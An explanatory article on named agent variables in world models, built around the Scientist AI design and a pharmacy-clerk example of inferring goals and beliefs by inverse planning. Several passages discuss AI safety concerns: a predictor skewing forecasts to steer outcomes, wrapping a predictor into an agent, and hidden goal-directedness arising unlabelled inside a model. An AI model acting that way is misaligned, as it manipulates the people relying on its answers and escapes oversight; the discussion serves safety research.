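# Named variables for agents in world models

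## Why give each agent in a world model its own named variable?

A world model is a system's representation of how the world works, which the system uses to explain the data it has and predict events it has not seen. A weather service's model of the atmosphere is one example. A far more general model, covering medicine, markets and office politics at once, would have to represent agents, meaning people, firms, animals and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that observe their surroundings and act to achieve goals. One proposal in AI safety would give each agent its own labeled variable, holding that agent's goals and beliefs. People who use the model could then see which agents it assumes, inspect them, and stop them from shaping its answers.

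The proposal matters most for Scientist AI, a design for a question-answering system that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safer alternative to AI systems that plan and act by themselves. Scientist AI would still have to predict people, who do have goals.

### A pharmacy and its clerk

Suppose a pharmacy runs short of stock on 10% of nights. Every night a clerk counts the shelves and writes "short" or "not short" in a book, and the owner normally sees only the book. Before anyone reads an entry, there is a 95% probability that the clerk wants to keep accurate records and a 5% probability that the clerk wants to hide shortfalls.

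A causal graph of this pharmacy needs three variables. Stock is either short or not short on a given night. Goal is what the clerk wants, either accuracy or hiding shortages, and it stays the same from night to night. Record is the entry in the book. Arrows run from Stock and Goal to Record because the entry depends on both. No arrow joins Stock and Goal because the clerk's goal doesn't affect the stock. The graph also needs a rule for setting Record. Record matches Stock if the goal is accuracy, and is always "not short" if the goal is hiding.

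Stock and Goal are latent variables, meaning that the owner does not observe them directly and has to infer them from what they help to explain. A fuller graph would put the clerk's belief about the shelves between Stock and Record, because a clerk can miscount. This clerk counts perfectly, so the belief always matches Stock and the graph can omit it. The goal, the belief and the rule for choosing an entry make up the clerk's agent variable.

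The whole graph is one theory, a candidate causal account of the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a theory as something that gives every variable a set of parents (its direct causes), some independent noise, and a mechanism that computes the variable's value from the parents and the noise. Record has Stock and Goal as parents and, in this simple version, no noise. Stock has no parents and gets its value from noise alone.

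A world model holds many theories at once and assigns each a probability. Before the data come in, that probability is the theory's prior. In the Scientist AI design the prior depends on description length, the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a theory three bits longer than its rival starts with an eighth of the rival's probability. The data then turn the prior into a posterior:

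posterior of a theory ∝ 2^(−description length) × probability of the data under that theory

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The terms "prior" and "posterior" also apply to variables inside a theory. The 95% and 5% are the prior on Goal, and the probabilities that remain reasonable after a month of entries are its posterior.

To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each by its posterior probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents this averaging as a safety feature. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the average still assigns some probability to harm. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, more or less by accident, and produce a model that gives an overconfident answer.

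### Why good theories of human data contain agents

Including Goal helps the owner explain errors in the clerk's records. A simpler theory leaves it out and treats Record as a copy of Stock with an occasional error. Over the first few entries, that theory is hard to improve on because it is shorter, but it starts to do worse once the owner spot-checks the shelves. Honest miscounts would fall in both directions, whereas a clerk who hides shortfalls errs in one direction only, on every short night, and a single two-valued variable explains all of these errors. Knowing the clerk's goal also allows a decent guess about a new situation, such as the week after the owner announces an audit, which the simpler theory doesn't.

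Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) argue in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that the most natural way to predict an agent is to attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to it, because those attributions carry over to untested situations. They also derive bounds on how far behaviour alone can support such predictions, so the owner could attribute a goal to the clerk that fits everything the clerk has done so far and still mispredict what the clerk does next month.

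Most of the text a general world model could learn from reflects its writers' goals as well as its subject. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design, that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate. A sports pundit, for example, may hedge a forecast to avoid losing credibility. The forecast then depends partly on the teams and partly on what the pundit wants, and a theory that doesn't represent the pundit's goal will treat the caution as evidence that the teams are evenly matched.

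In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that facts about the world, including people's mental states, typically cause what people say. One such fact can explain statements by many speakers in many contexts, which makes the theory compact. They offer this as an assumption that experiments should test. They also class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so a model can generally only infer their probability.

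### Predicting an agent, simulating one and being one

A world model can represent many agents without being an agent itself. Saying loosely that an AI "understands people" conflates several things, which the pharmacy example helps to separate.

The owner's graph predicts the clerk, who is an agent, using only a two-valued variable and a rule. No part of it counts bottles or weighs options. A bigger model could contain a detailed simulation of the clerk, which would work out what the clerk sees, how the owner would react to each possible entry, and which reaction suits the clerk best. That simulation involves planning, but the model uses the result only to make a forecast. A system that is itself an agent chooses its outputs for their effects, as a stock-forecasting program would if it skewed its numbers to make the owner order more. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example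 of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and has to predict Brazil's results. The player could make a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then throwing the game.

A simulation is easy to turn into an agent. A language model that has learned only to match human text has no goals, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. But a programmer can write a goal into its input, carry out the next step it proposes, and repeat. Each output is a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written, and the model and programmer together pursue the goal. A user could convert Scientist AI in the same way by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results.

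*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that a world model can be extracted from the policy (the rule for choosing actions) of a sufficiently general agent, and that the agent needs a more accurate model to perform better or achieve more complex goals. This does not imply that world models contain agents or are agents themselves.

The Scientist AI papers define an agent by three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply fits its probabilities to the data has no comparable preference, but it would have one if its designers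 counted one class double. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Bengio and his co-authors claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

The clerk has a pen, a goal and the ability to count. The graph contains a variable that describes the clerk's goal, but containing that variable doesn't give the graph a goal.

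### The Scientist AI design

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain the observations, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. An inference machine, which is a neural network, uses those theories to answer questions. It takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. Summing the predictions of every possible theory would take too much computation, so the network learns to approximate the sum, partly by training on artificial examples that the world model generates.

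The 2026 version calls the network the Predictor and pairs it with an Explainer, a second trained component that suggests which latent statements are relevant to a question. The Predictor then estimates the probability of those statements. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.05 to "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

The theories are much smaller than the network that computes their consequences, and the 2025 paper uses the game of Go to show why. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. Similarly, a theory can be short enough for a person to read even if the network is opaque. The agent labels are part of the theories, and the variables inside the network do not automatically get them.

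The design limits two of the pillars, affordances and goals. The system's affordances are restricted because it can only output probability estimates. Its training objective depends on a fixed body of data and never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, which is supposed to prevent goals from forming. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, interviewing Bengio, compared this to a weather model, which has no stake in whether it rains.

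Much of this is still a plan. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check*). In its own overview, LawZero describes the work as underway. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on short theories about narrow domains.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio gives a reason for naming the variables. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out about things nobody observed.) Training normally teaches a model to answer questions about variables for which it has seen examples. Nobody can supply examples of a hidden cause, so a model might rely on one without there being any way to ask about it. Bengio's strategy is to express hidden causes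 in the same ordinary language as the observations. The owner can then ask for the probability of a sentence such as "The clerk wants to hide shortfalls."

The 2025 paper mentions an author's intentions as one likely cause of the fact that someone wrote a sentence, but it leaves the system to discover such causes and does not require a variable for every agent. Reserving a labelled place for each agent's goals and beliefs extends this idea.

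### What the names are for

The most modest benefit of named variables is that they show which agents a theory assumes. This is hard to see in existing systems. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the partial world models in today's language-model agents as spread across prompts, network weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect and update. In the pharmacy graph, by contrast, the clerk has its own variable, so anyone can find it.

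Inspection means examining what the model attributes to an agent, and why. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) gives a working example from Werewolf, a party game in which players conceal their roles. For each AI player, the system can store the probability that each other player has each role. These probabilities carry more information than a single suspicion score. When someone claims to be the seer, a role on the villagers' side, the claim can raise both the probability that the player is the seer and the probability that the player is a werewolf bluffing. The system can also record which event triggered each change, so a person can replay the game and find out why a belief changed. The pharmacy's owner could trace changes to each entry of the posterior on Goal in the same way.

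Named variables can let researchers experiment on a model as well as inspect it. The model in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) has separate variables for desire, belief and goal, and a researcher can set the desire or the belief by hand before the model predicts the goal. However, the model learns only goals and beliefs from lists that its designers fixed in advance, and its training relies on a simulator to supply the true mental states, which is not available for a real pharmacy.

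The most ambitious of the promised benefits is keeping agents from steering the answers. The owner wants to know whether the shelves were short on Tuesday, which is a question about Stock, not about what the clerk would write in Record. With Goal in the graph, the model can discount an entry by the chance that the clerk is hiding something. Training data that attribute every claim to its source serve the same purpose. Labels also let a filter identify questions about agents. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of Scientist AI could refuse questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD.

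These benefits extend only to labelled agents. The pharmacy graph treats Stock as pure chance, with a shortage on one night in ten. But if a porter is stealing from the stockroom and carefully choosing his nights, Stock's mechanism represents the behaviour of someone with a goal, and no variable names him. This is unlabelled agency, which is goal-directed behaviour produced by a component that nobody has marked as an agent. The system that answers the owner's questions might also contain it. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one commenter objected that a powerful enough predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever its world model fails to match reality.

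Fornasiere and colleagues expect explicit causal reasoning to make goals harder to hide. That is a reasonable hope, but when a graph has one box marked "agent", readers may assume that the other boxes are not agents, which the label alone does not show.

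## How does an agent variable infer goals and beliefs from behaviour?

The world model can't directly observe the goals and beliefs of the pharmacy's clerk, so it infers them from the entries in the book and stores the result in the clerk's agent variable. The usual method is inverse planning. A modeller specifies how an agent with given goals and beliefs would act, then works out which goals and beliefs would have made the observed actions likely.

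*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of computer graphics. Both problems have many possible answers. A clerk who writes "not short" on a short night may be dishonest, careless or misinformed, and the entry looks the same in every case. An observer can tell these explanations apart only by using prior probabilities and further evidence. Inverse planning rests on a broader account called Bayesian theory of mind, in which an observer infers someone's beliefs, desires and perceptions together as a single problem in probability.

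### From goal to action

Before a model can run planning backwards it needs a forward version, a recipe that generates behaviour from a goal. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, give a short one for a player who hunts for keys in a maze, and it carries over to the pharmacy almost unchanged. Their equations fold what the player sees into the belief update. Separating the two gives six steps:

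1. Goal prior, P(goal). The agent starts with a goal. For the clerk, the probabilities are 0.95 for accuracy and 0.05 for hiding shortfalls.
2. World state, P(state). The shelves are short with probability 0.1.
3. Observation, P(what the agent sees | state). The clerk looks at the shelves, and might miss one.
4. Belief update, P(belief | what the agent sees, earlier belief). The clerk comes to believe that stock is short or not short.
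5. Action choice, P(action | belief, goal). The clerk writes an entry. The shelves affect the entry only through what the clerk believes about them.
6. State transition, P(next state | state, action). A maze player who picks up a key changes the maze. The clerk's entry leaves the shelves as they were, and the next night's stock is a fresh draw.

Steps 3 to 6 then repeat for as long as the agent keeps acting.

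Someone watching an agent has a separate view of the world, and often a worse one. The pharmacy's owner, for example, sees the shelves only at a stocktake. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) use a separate variable for what the watcher sees of the world, so the agent and the watcher can each know things the other doesn't. They represent a belief as a set of possible worlds, each with a weight. When a player opens a box and finds it empty, the player's weight on every world with a key in that box drops to zero.

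### The choice rule

Without noise in the pharmacy's graph, one mismatch would prove that the clerk was hiding shortfalls, which is harsh on anyone who has ever ticked the wrong box. Modellers usually allow for slips with a noisy-rational rule, also known as a Boltzmann or softmax rule:

P(action | belief, goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is how well it serves the goal, given what the agent believes, minus any penalty for taking it. In a maze, the value is typically the negative of the remaining distance. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. The probabilities depend only on differences in value. An action whose value is one unit higher than another's is exp(β) times as likely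 to be chosen.

Let β be 3 for the clerk. The entry that fits the clerk's goal is worth one unit, and the other is worth nothing.

exp(3 × 1) = 20.086

exp(3 × 0) = 1

P(preferred entry) = 20.086 ÷ (20.086 + 1) = 0.953

P(other entry) = 1 ÷ (20.086 + 1) = 0.047

About one entry in twenty-one is a slip, whichever goal the clerk has.

### Two bad nights

Running the recipe backwards means multiplying together the probabilities of all the steps in one complete story about the agent, then comparing the result with the results for rival stories. In the notation of the key-hunting model:

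P(goal, beliefs, states | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first state) × P(first belief | first state) × the product, over all time steps, of P(action | previous belief, goal) × P(next state | previous state, action) × P(next belief | next state)

When there are few possibilities, a computer can do this inference exactly. It lists every combination of goal and starting state and weights each by its prior probability. Each time the agent acts, the computer multiplies every weight by the probability of that action under that combination. Dividing each weight by the total gives the combination's posterior probability.

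Now suppose the clerk writes "not short" in the book two nights in a row, and a later stocktake shows that the shelves were short both nights. The stocktake establishes the state, and since the clerk still counts perfectly, the clerk must have believed the shelves were short. Only the goal is unknown. Both entries were slips if the clerk wants accuracy, but they were the preferred entries if the clerk wants to hide shortfalls.

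Accuracy: 0.95 × 0.04743 × 0.04743 = 0.00214

Hiding: 0.05 × 0.95257 × 0.95257 = 0.04537

Total: 0.00214 + 0.04537 = 0.04751

P(hiding | both entries) = 0.04537 ÷ 0.04751 = 0.955

Two entries have raised the probability of the hiding goal from 5% to 51.4% and then to 95.5%. The odds of hiding start at 1 to 19, and each of these entries multiplies them by 20.09, the ratio of 0.953 to 0.047. Nights when the shelves really were full don't change the odds, since both goals then favour the same entry.

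The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, which describes a clerk who makes the wrong entry more than a quarter of the time, the same two nights would raise the probability of hiding to only 28%. With β = 5, they would raise it to 99.9%. Researchers often assume a value of β for agents in general instead of measuring it for the particular agent. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), for example, fixes β at 0.5 in advance for all four experiments.

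The stocktake matters even more. Without it, two "not short" entries would raise the probability of hiding from 5% to only 6%, because an honest clerk writes "not short" on 86% of nights anyway. It would take about thirty such entries in a row to reach the 51% that a single audited night gives. An owner who never checks the shelves can still learn about the clerk, but slowly, and only from an unusual lack of reported shortages.

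Learning about the clerk also changes what the owner can infer about the stock from the book. Before the two bad nights, a "not short" entry left a 1.1% chance that stock was short. Afterwards, the same entry leaves a 9.6% chance, close to the 10% the owner would assume without opening the book.

### An honest clerk with a wrong belief

All of this took the clerk's belief to be the same as the true state of the shelves. Suppose instead that the clerk counts at six, the pharmacy closes at eight, and on three short nights in ten the stock runs out only after the count. On those nights an honest clerk believes the shelves are full and writes "not short" in good faith. The probability that an honest clerk makes that entry on a short night is now

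0.3 × 0.953 + 0.7 × 0.047 = 0.319

A clerk who is hiding shortfalls still makes the false entry with probability 0.953. Each false entry now multiplies the odds of hiding by about 3, rather than 20 as before, so two of them raise the probability of hiding from 5% to 32%. A model with a goal variable but no belief variable can explain a false entry only as a slip or as dishonesty, and after two of them it would assign dishonesty a probability close to 1. It would also mispredict the effect of the owner moving the count to closing time, which would prevent the honest clerk's errors but not the dishonest clerk's.

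Psychologists have long used false beliefs to test whether children understand other minds. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. The child has to say where Sally will look for the toy, and the right answer is the basket. The child also has to say where the toy is now and where it was at first, which shows whether they followed the story. Children begin to answer the question about Sally correctly at three or four, but do so reliably only at five or six. A model that represents only Sally's goal and the toy's actual location will wrongly predict that she will look in the box.

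Sally's goal is clear from the start, but in ordinary life an observer has to infer both the goal and the belief from the same few actions. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. The three trucks that might come are Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

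People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building. That truck isn't in the scene, so a model that limits his possible goals to the things he could walk to cannot infer the right one. The two conclusions also depend on each other. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if he wanted something else and thought it might be behind the building, and turning back shows that the Lebanese truck wasn't what he wanted.

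### Do people reason like this?

Most of the evidence for inverse planning comes from comparing its output with the judgements of people who watched the same behaviour. In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested the simpler case, in which the agent can see the whole maze and has no false beliefs. Sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move across a grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. In each of 99 clips, the animation paused partway and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Another sixteen people saw more of the path before judging what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people saw up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

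When an alien walked around a wall with a gap it could have gone straight through, viewers rated the goal on the far side of the gap as less likely. They did not do so when the wall was solid and the alien walked the same path. The choice rule accounts for this effect because its denominator sums over every available action, including the ones the agent did not take.

The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule of thumb. In the first version, the alien had a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change along the way, and in the third, it could stop at a subgoal before the final goal. The rule of thumb was that the alien wanted whatever it had most recently moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each one's predictions and people's average judgements on clips not used for fitting.

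| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model, because an alien heading for something usually wants it. The two differed on a small set of clips in which the latest move fitted two goals equally well. People remembered that the alien had ignored the gap earlier and rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule of thumb rated them about equal. The case for planning over simple cues therefore rests more on the third experiment, where the difference was large (0.96 versus 0.54).

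No version did best on every task, and the one that did best on future routes did badly on earlier goals. People seem to consider different kinds of goal for different tasks. Subgoals are also too flexible, because a long enough list of them can explain any path. The planning model handles this by giving complicated goals a lower prior, much as each extra bit of description lowers a theory's prior in Scientist AI. An alien that takes one small detour probably has no subgoal, but if it starts from several places and passes through the same spot each time, the evidence for a subgoal outweighs its lower prior.

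A low fitted β may reflect a poor list of goals as much as a careless agent. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2, even though the aliens were the same. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of goal, so it had to treat detours as noise.

### Adding beliefs

The 2017 experiments used the food trucks and allowed the agent to have false beliefs about the world. Sixteen people watched the student's path in 78 scenarios and rated how much he liked each truck and what he had first believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues left out five scenarios that made no sense for a rational agent and analysed the other 73.

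In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from the agent's search. The agent always preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, but the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. The carts could be arranged in six ways, with four combinations of open and closed, giving 24 possible worlds. In one scenario, the agent looked at the north spot, went to check the west spot, and came back to eat at the north one. Most of the 176 participants worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west, closed. If the agent had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look in the east.

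There were three alternatives to the full model. In one, the agent always knows the true state of the world, and in another, walking takes no effort. The third left out mental states and predicted people's ratings directly from features of the agent's movement, using weights fitted separately to each experiment.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
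| Agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The score of −0.02 on beliefs was almost inevitable, because a model in which nobody can be wrong cannot represent a false belief. The fall from 0.91 to 0.72 on desires is more informative. Leaving out beliefs makes inferences about what the agent wants less accurate, so a modeller who cares only about goals still needs a belief variable. The movement-cue model is harder to dismiss. It matched the full model on beliefs using ten fitted weights, although its predictions fell into two clusters where people's ratings varied smoothly. It did worse than the full model on desires, and on the unseen carts it reached only 0.61 even with 48 weights.

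An observer can learn about the world by watching an agent, as the viewers did with the carts and as the owner does when using the clerk's book to learn about the shelves. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which players needed an amulet but did not know which wizard had it. They could search for themselves or pay a little to watch another player who knew. The paper's model inferred the other player's goal and estimated how much the next few moves would reveal. Its predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.83 with how long they did. Two halves of the human players correlated with each other at 0.80, so the model had little room to do better.

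High correlations of this kind show that inverse planning reasons about agents much as people do, but not that either infers the agents' mental states correctly. The experimenters drew the paths of the aliens and the hungry student, so there were no real goals or beliefs to check the inferences against. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, raise this problem and test the models on real behaviour instead. They asked volunteers to steer a figure through six mazes, sometimes with full information and sometimes unsure of the destination or the path, and scored each model on how well it predicted the next moves. The model that tracked every mental state at once quickly needed too much computation to run exactly, and it was not reliably more accurate. A system that started with simple models, and brought in more complex ones only when the simple ones stopped predicting well, needed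 less computation and predicted better. A world model with thousands of agents could probably do something similar, and keep full belief variables only for the few people whose behaviour simpler models predict poorly.

### Agents who don't think far enough ahead

The noisy-rational rule assumes that the agent knows the best plan but occasionally does something else at random. Many human mistakes are not random in this way. For example, a person who has not thought far enough ahead can make a series of moves that fit together but lead to a dead end. The rule also requires a lot of computation, because the observer needs the value of every action, and calculating those values can mean finding the optimal solution to the agent's whole problem for every goal it might have.

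Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, deal with both problems by moving the noise from acting to planning. Their agent draws a search budget at random, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops thinking. It then searches ahead from where it stands, and picks which situation to explore next with probability

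P(explore a situation) ∝ exp(−estimated total cost of reaching the goal that way ÷ γ)

where γ sets how erratic the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent takes the partial plan it has and follows it. It thinks again only when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search inverts this planner to infer the agent's goal from its moves. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the observer extends only the plans that have run out, then multiplies each particle's weight by how well it predicted what happened. If too few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm can drop those with low weight and copy those with high weight. It can also bring back a goal that it discarded too early, or redo a plan from the point where the agent departed from it. Because the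 agent plans a little at a time, the observer can too, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

One test case for Sequential Inverse Plan Search is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed two other keys to get there. It can now never reach the gem. Some older methods for recognising plans cannot explain this behaviour because they assume that the agent's goal is always achievable. Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers that the agent wants the blue gem, because a short-sighted search for that gem produces this mistake. A clerk who makes a false entry to hide a shortfall the night before an announced stocktake has made the same kind of mistake, and an observer who assumed good planning would treat the entry as evidence in the clerk's favour.

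Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a complete policy for each possible goal and applies the noisy-rational rule to it. Three-quarters of the way through each path, their method ranked the true goal first in 74% of the key-and-gem problems, against 33% for the baseline, which is no better than guessing among the three gems. On a computer-security problem with 20 possible goals and around 10³⁰ states, the figures were 87% and 5%. Their method took 0.86 seconds per step in the gem mazes, against 154 seconds for the baseline. The baseline was more accurate on the smallest problem, a taxi in a world of 125 states, by 92% to 67%. A version of the baseline that received the agents' paths in advance was also more accurate than their method at this stage in all four domains, but it can't be used to follow an agent live.

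In a small pilot, eight people judged ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The new method's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for the baseline with advance knowledge. One path shows why the baseline did worse. The agent picked up a key, went on, and then doubled back for another. As soon as the agent turned back, people stopped thinking the yellow gem was its goal. The baseline still rated the yellow gem as likely, because its noisy-rational rule treats backtracking as a series of random errors.

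The method was also tested on real people with real goals, unlike in the alien and food-truck studies. On paths from five volunteers, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% in a block-stacking task, again three-quarters of the way through. The sample is small, but the results are encouraging because nobody knew how the volunteers planned. A badly wrong assumption about the planner can still greatly reduce accuracy, which fell from 87% to 43% when simulated block-stackers used a much cruder measure of progress than the method assumed.

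### What a belief variable costs

The 2020 version had no separate beliefs and chose among a short, fixed list of final goals. Later work has loosened both limits. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends the approach to open-ended goals by proposing candidate goals as the agent acts. The key-hunting model of Ying and colleagues adds hidden keys that the player knows about and the observer doesn't. In a test with 100 participants and 18 mazes, the model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about beliefs. For a version that expected players to move closer to their gem without stopping to fetch keys, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.04.

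That player knows everything, so each belief is a single state of the world. A player who is unsure where the keys are needs a belief that is itself a probability distribution, and the number of possible beliefs grows quickly. In *Understanding Epistemic Language*, Ying and colleagues keep that number finite by spreading a fixed number of equal portions of probability over the possible states. Three portions over four states give 20 possible beliefs. Over forty states they give 11,480, and the computer has to combine each of them with every goal and every starting state. The computation is manageable for a clerk with two goals and one shelf, but it would be much larger for a clerk who suspects that the owner suspects something. Baker and colleagues left beliefs about other people's beliefs to future research.

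Some newer systems use language models for part of this inference. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes one in which a language model helps estimate how likely an action is under a given belief and goal. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a system that goes further, building the agent model itself as the situation requires and then inferring goals, rewards, costs and beliefs together. In most of the experiments behind inverse planning, though, the researchers had already decided which dot on the screen was the agent and what goals it might have.

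## How does a model create variables for agents nobody listed in advance?

Experiments on inverse planning usually supply the list of agents, but the pharmacy's owner has no such list. The world model has an agent variable for the clerk but none for the porter who steals from the stockroom, so it has to infer that the porter exists before it can label him.

### Models with an unknown number of objects

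Most probability models assume a closed universe, in which the modeller names every object at the start. Stuart Russell (2015) illustrates the limits of this assumption in *Unifying Logic and Probability* with a system that knows Bill is the father of William and Junior. In a closed universe, Bill has exactly two children, because different names must refer to different people and everyone has a name. He has at least one in an open universe, where William and Junior could be the same person and Bill could have other children nobody has mentioned.

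*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Bayesian Logic, or BLOG, a language for writing open-universe models. An ordinary causal graph generates a possible world by setting its variables one at a time, causes before effects. A BLOG model can also add objects along the way. A "number statement" gives the probability of each possible number of objects of some type, and a single rule then covers every object of that type. In an example from *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013), the number of balls is drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of six. A model of the pharmacy could draw the number of people with a stockroom key in the same way, and then draw a goal for each of them.

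Evidence changes the probable number of objects as well as their properties, and an object can be inferred without anyone observing it directly. Russell's example is Neptune, which astronomers discovered through observations of Uranus. A model could likewise infer the porter's existence from the shortages.

But an agent inferred like this is hard to name. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012), an unknown object can't have a fixed label, because the same symbol may refer to different objects in different possible worlds. "Agent 2" might be the porter in one world and a burglar in another, so it makes little sense to ask what agent 2 wants. The owner can still ask whether someone steals stock at night. The model would therefore have to label inferred agents with descriptions, such as "whoever steals stock at night", at least until they are identified.

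### The price of one more agent

Adding an agent makes a theory longer, so the agent has to improve predictions enough to make up for the added length. Suppose an auditor checks the shelves for 100 nights. The owner is away on ten of them, and stock runs short on nine of those ten nights and on one other night. An event with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to record, so the nights take fewer bits to record under a theory that predicts them well.

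If shortages are pure chance, with probability 0.1 every night, the cost is:

10 short nights × 3.32 bits + 90 full nights × 0.152 bits = 46.9 bits

The example now includes a porter who steals when the owner is away. The probability of a shortage is 0.9 on those nights and 1 in 90 on the others, which keeps the overall rate at 10%.

Owner away: 9 × 0.152 + 1 × 3.32 = 4.7 bits

Owner present: 89 × 0.016 + 1 × 6.49 = 7.9 bits

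Total: 12.6 bits

Including the porter in the theory shortens the description of the data by 34.3 bits. If it takes 40 bits to add him, the total is still 5.7 bits longer than without him, and the odds are about 53 to 1 against the theory that includes him. Another 100 nights with the same pattern would double the saving and make the odds about 400 million to 1 in that theory's favour.

A second agent should take fewer bits to describe than the first. Some of those 40 bits describe what any agent is like, such as that it has beliefs and tends to choose actions that serve its goal. A theory that already contains the clerk can reuse that description. If the porter's own details take only 15 bits, then after the first 100 nights the odds favour him by more than 600,000 to 1. General rules can make a theory much shorter. Russell estimates that the rules of chess fill about one page in first-order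 logic, where one rule can cover every piece and square, and about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which needs a separate statement for each case.

However, the rule that stock tends to run short when the owner is away predicts these nights exactly as well as a theory that includes the porter, and it is shorter. The porter is worth including only if his goal predicts something that this rule misses. Suppose the owner locks the stockroom and boxes start to disappear from the delivery bay. The rule would need an amendment, whereas a theory that includes a thief who wants the stock already predicts that he will probably look elsewhere. There is little reason to give the porter a variable in a world model trained only on data from one routine.

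A theory that includes the porter may score well, but the system still has to find it. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through possible worlds that spends more time in the more probable ones. The walk has to handle variables that exist in some worlds but not others. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an aircraft on radar, which has a rotor length only if it is a helicopter. Likewise, the porter's goal exists only in worlds with a porter.

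BLOG's default walk draws a new value for a variable from its causes alone, ignoring the effects the value has to explain. It might propose a porter who steals on Mondays, reject him because he doesn't fit the shortages, and repeat this thousands of times. Arora and colleagues' method builds a candidate world for each possible value and chooses among them partly by how well each fits the evidence. This made inference much faster on several test cases.

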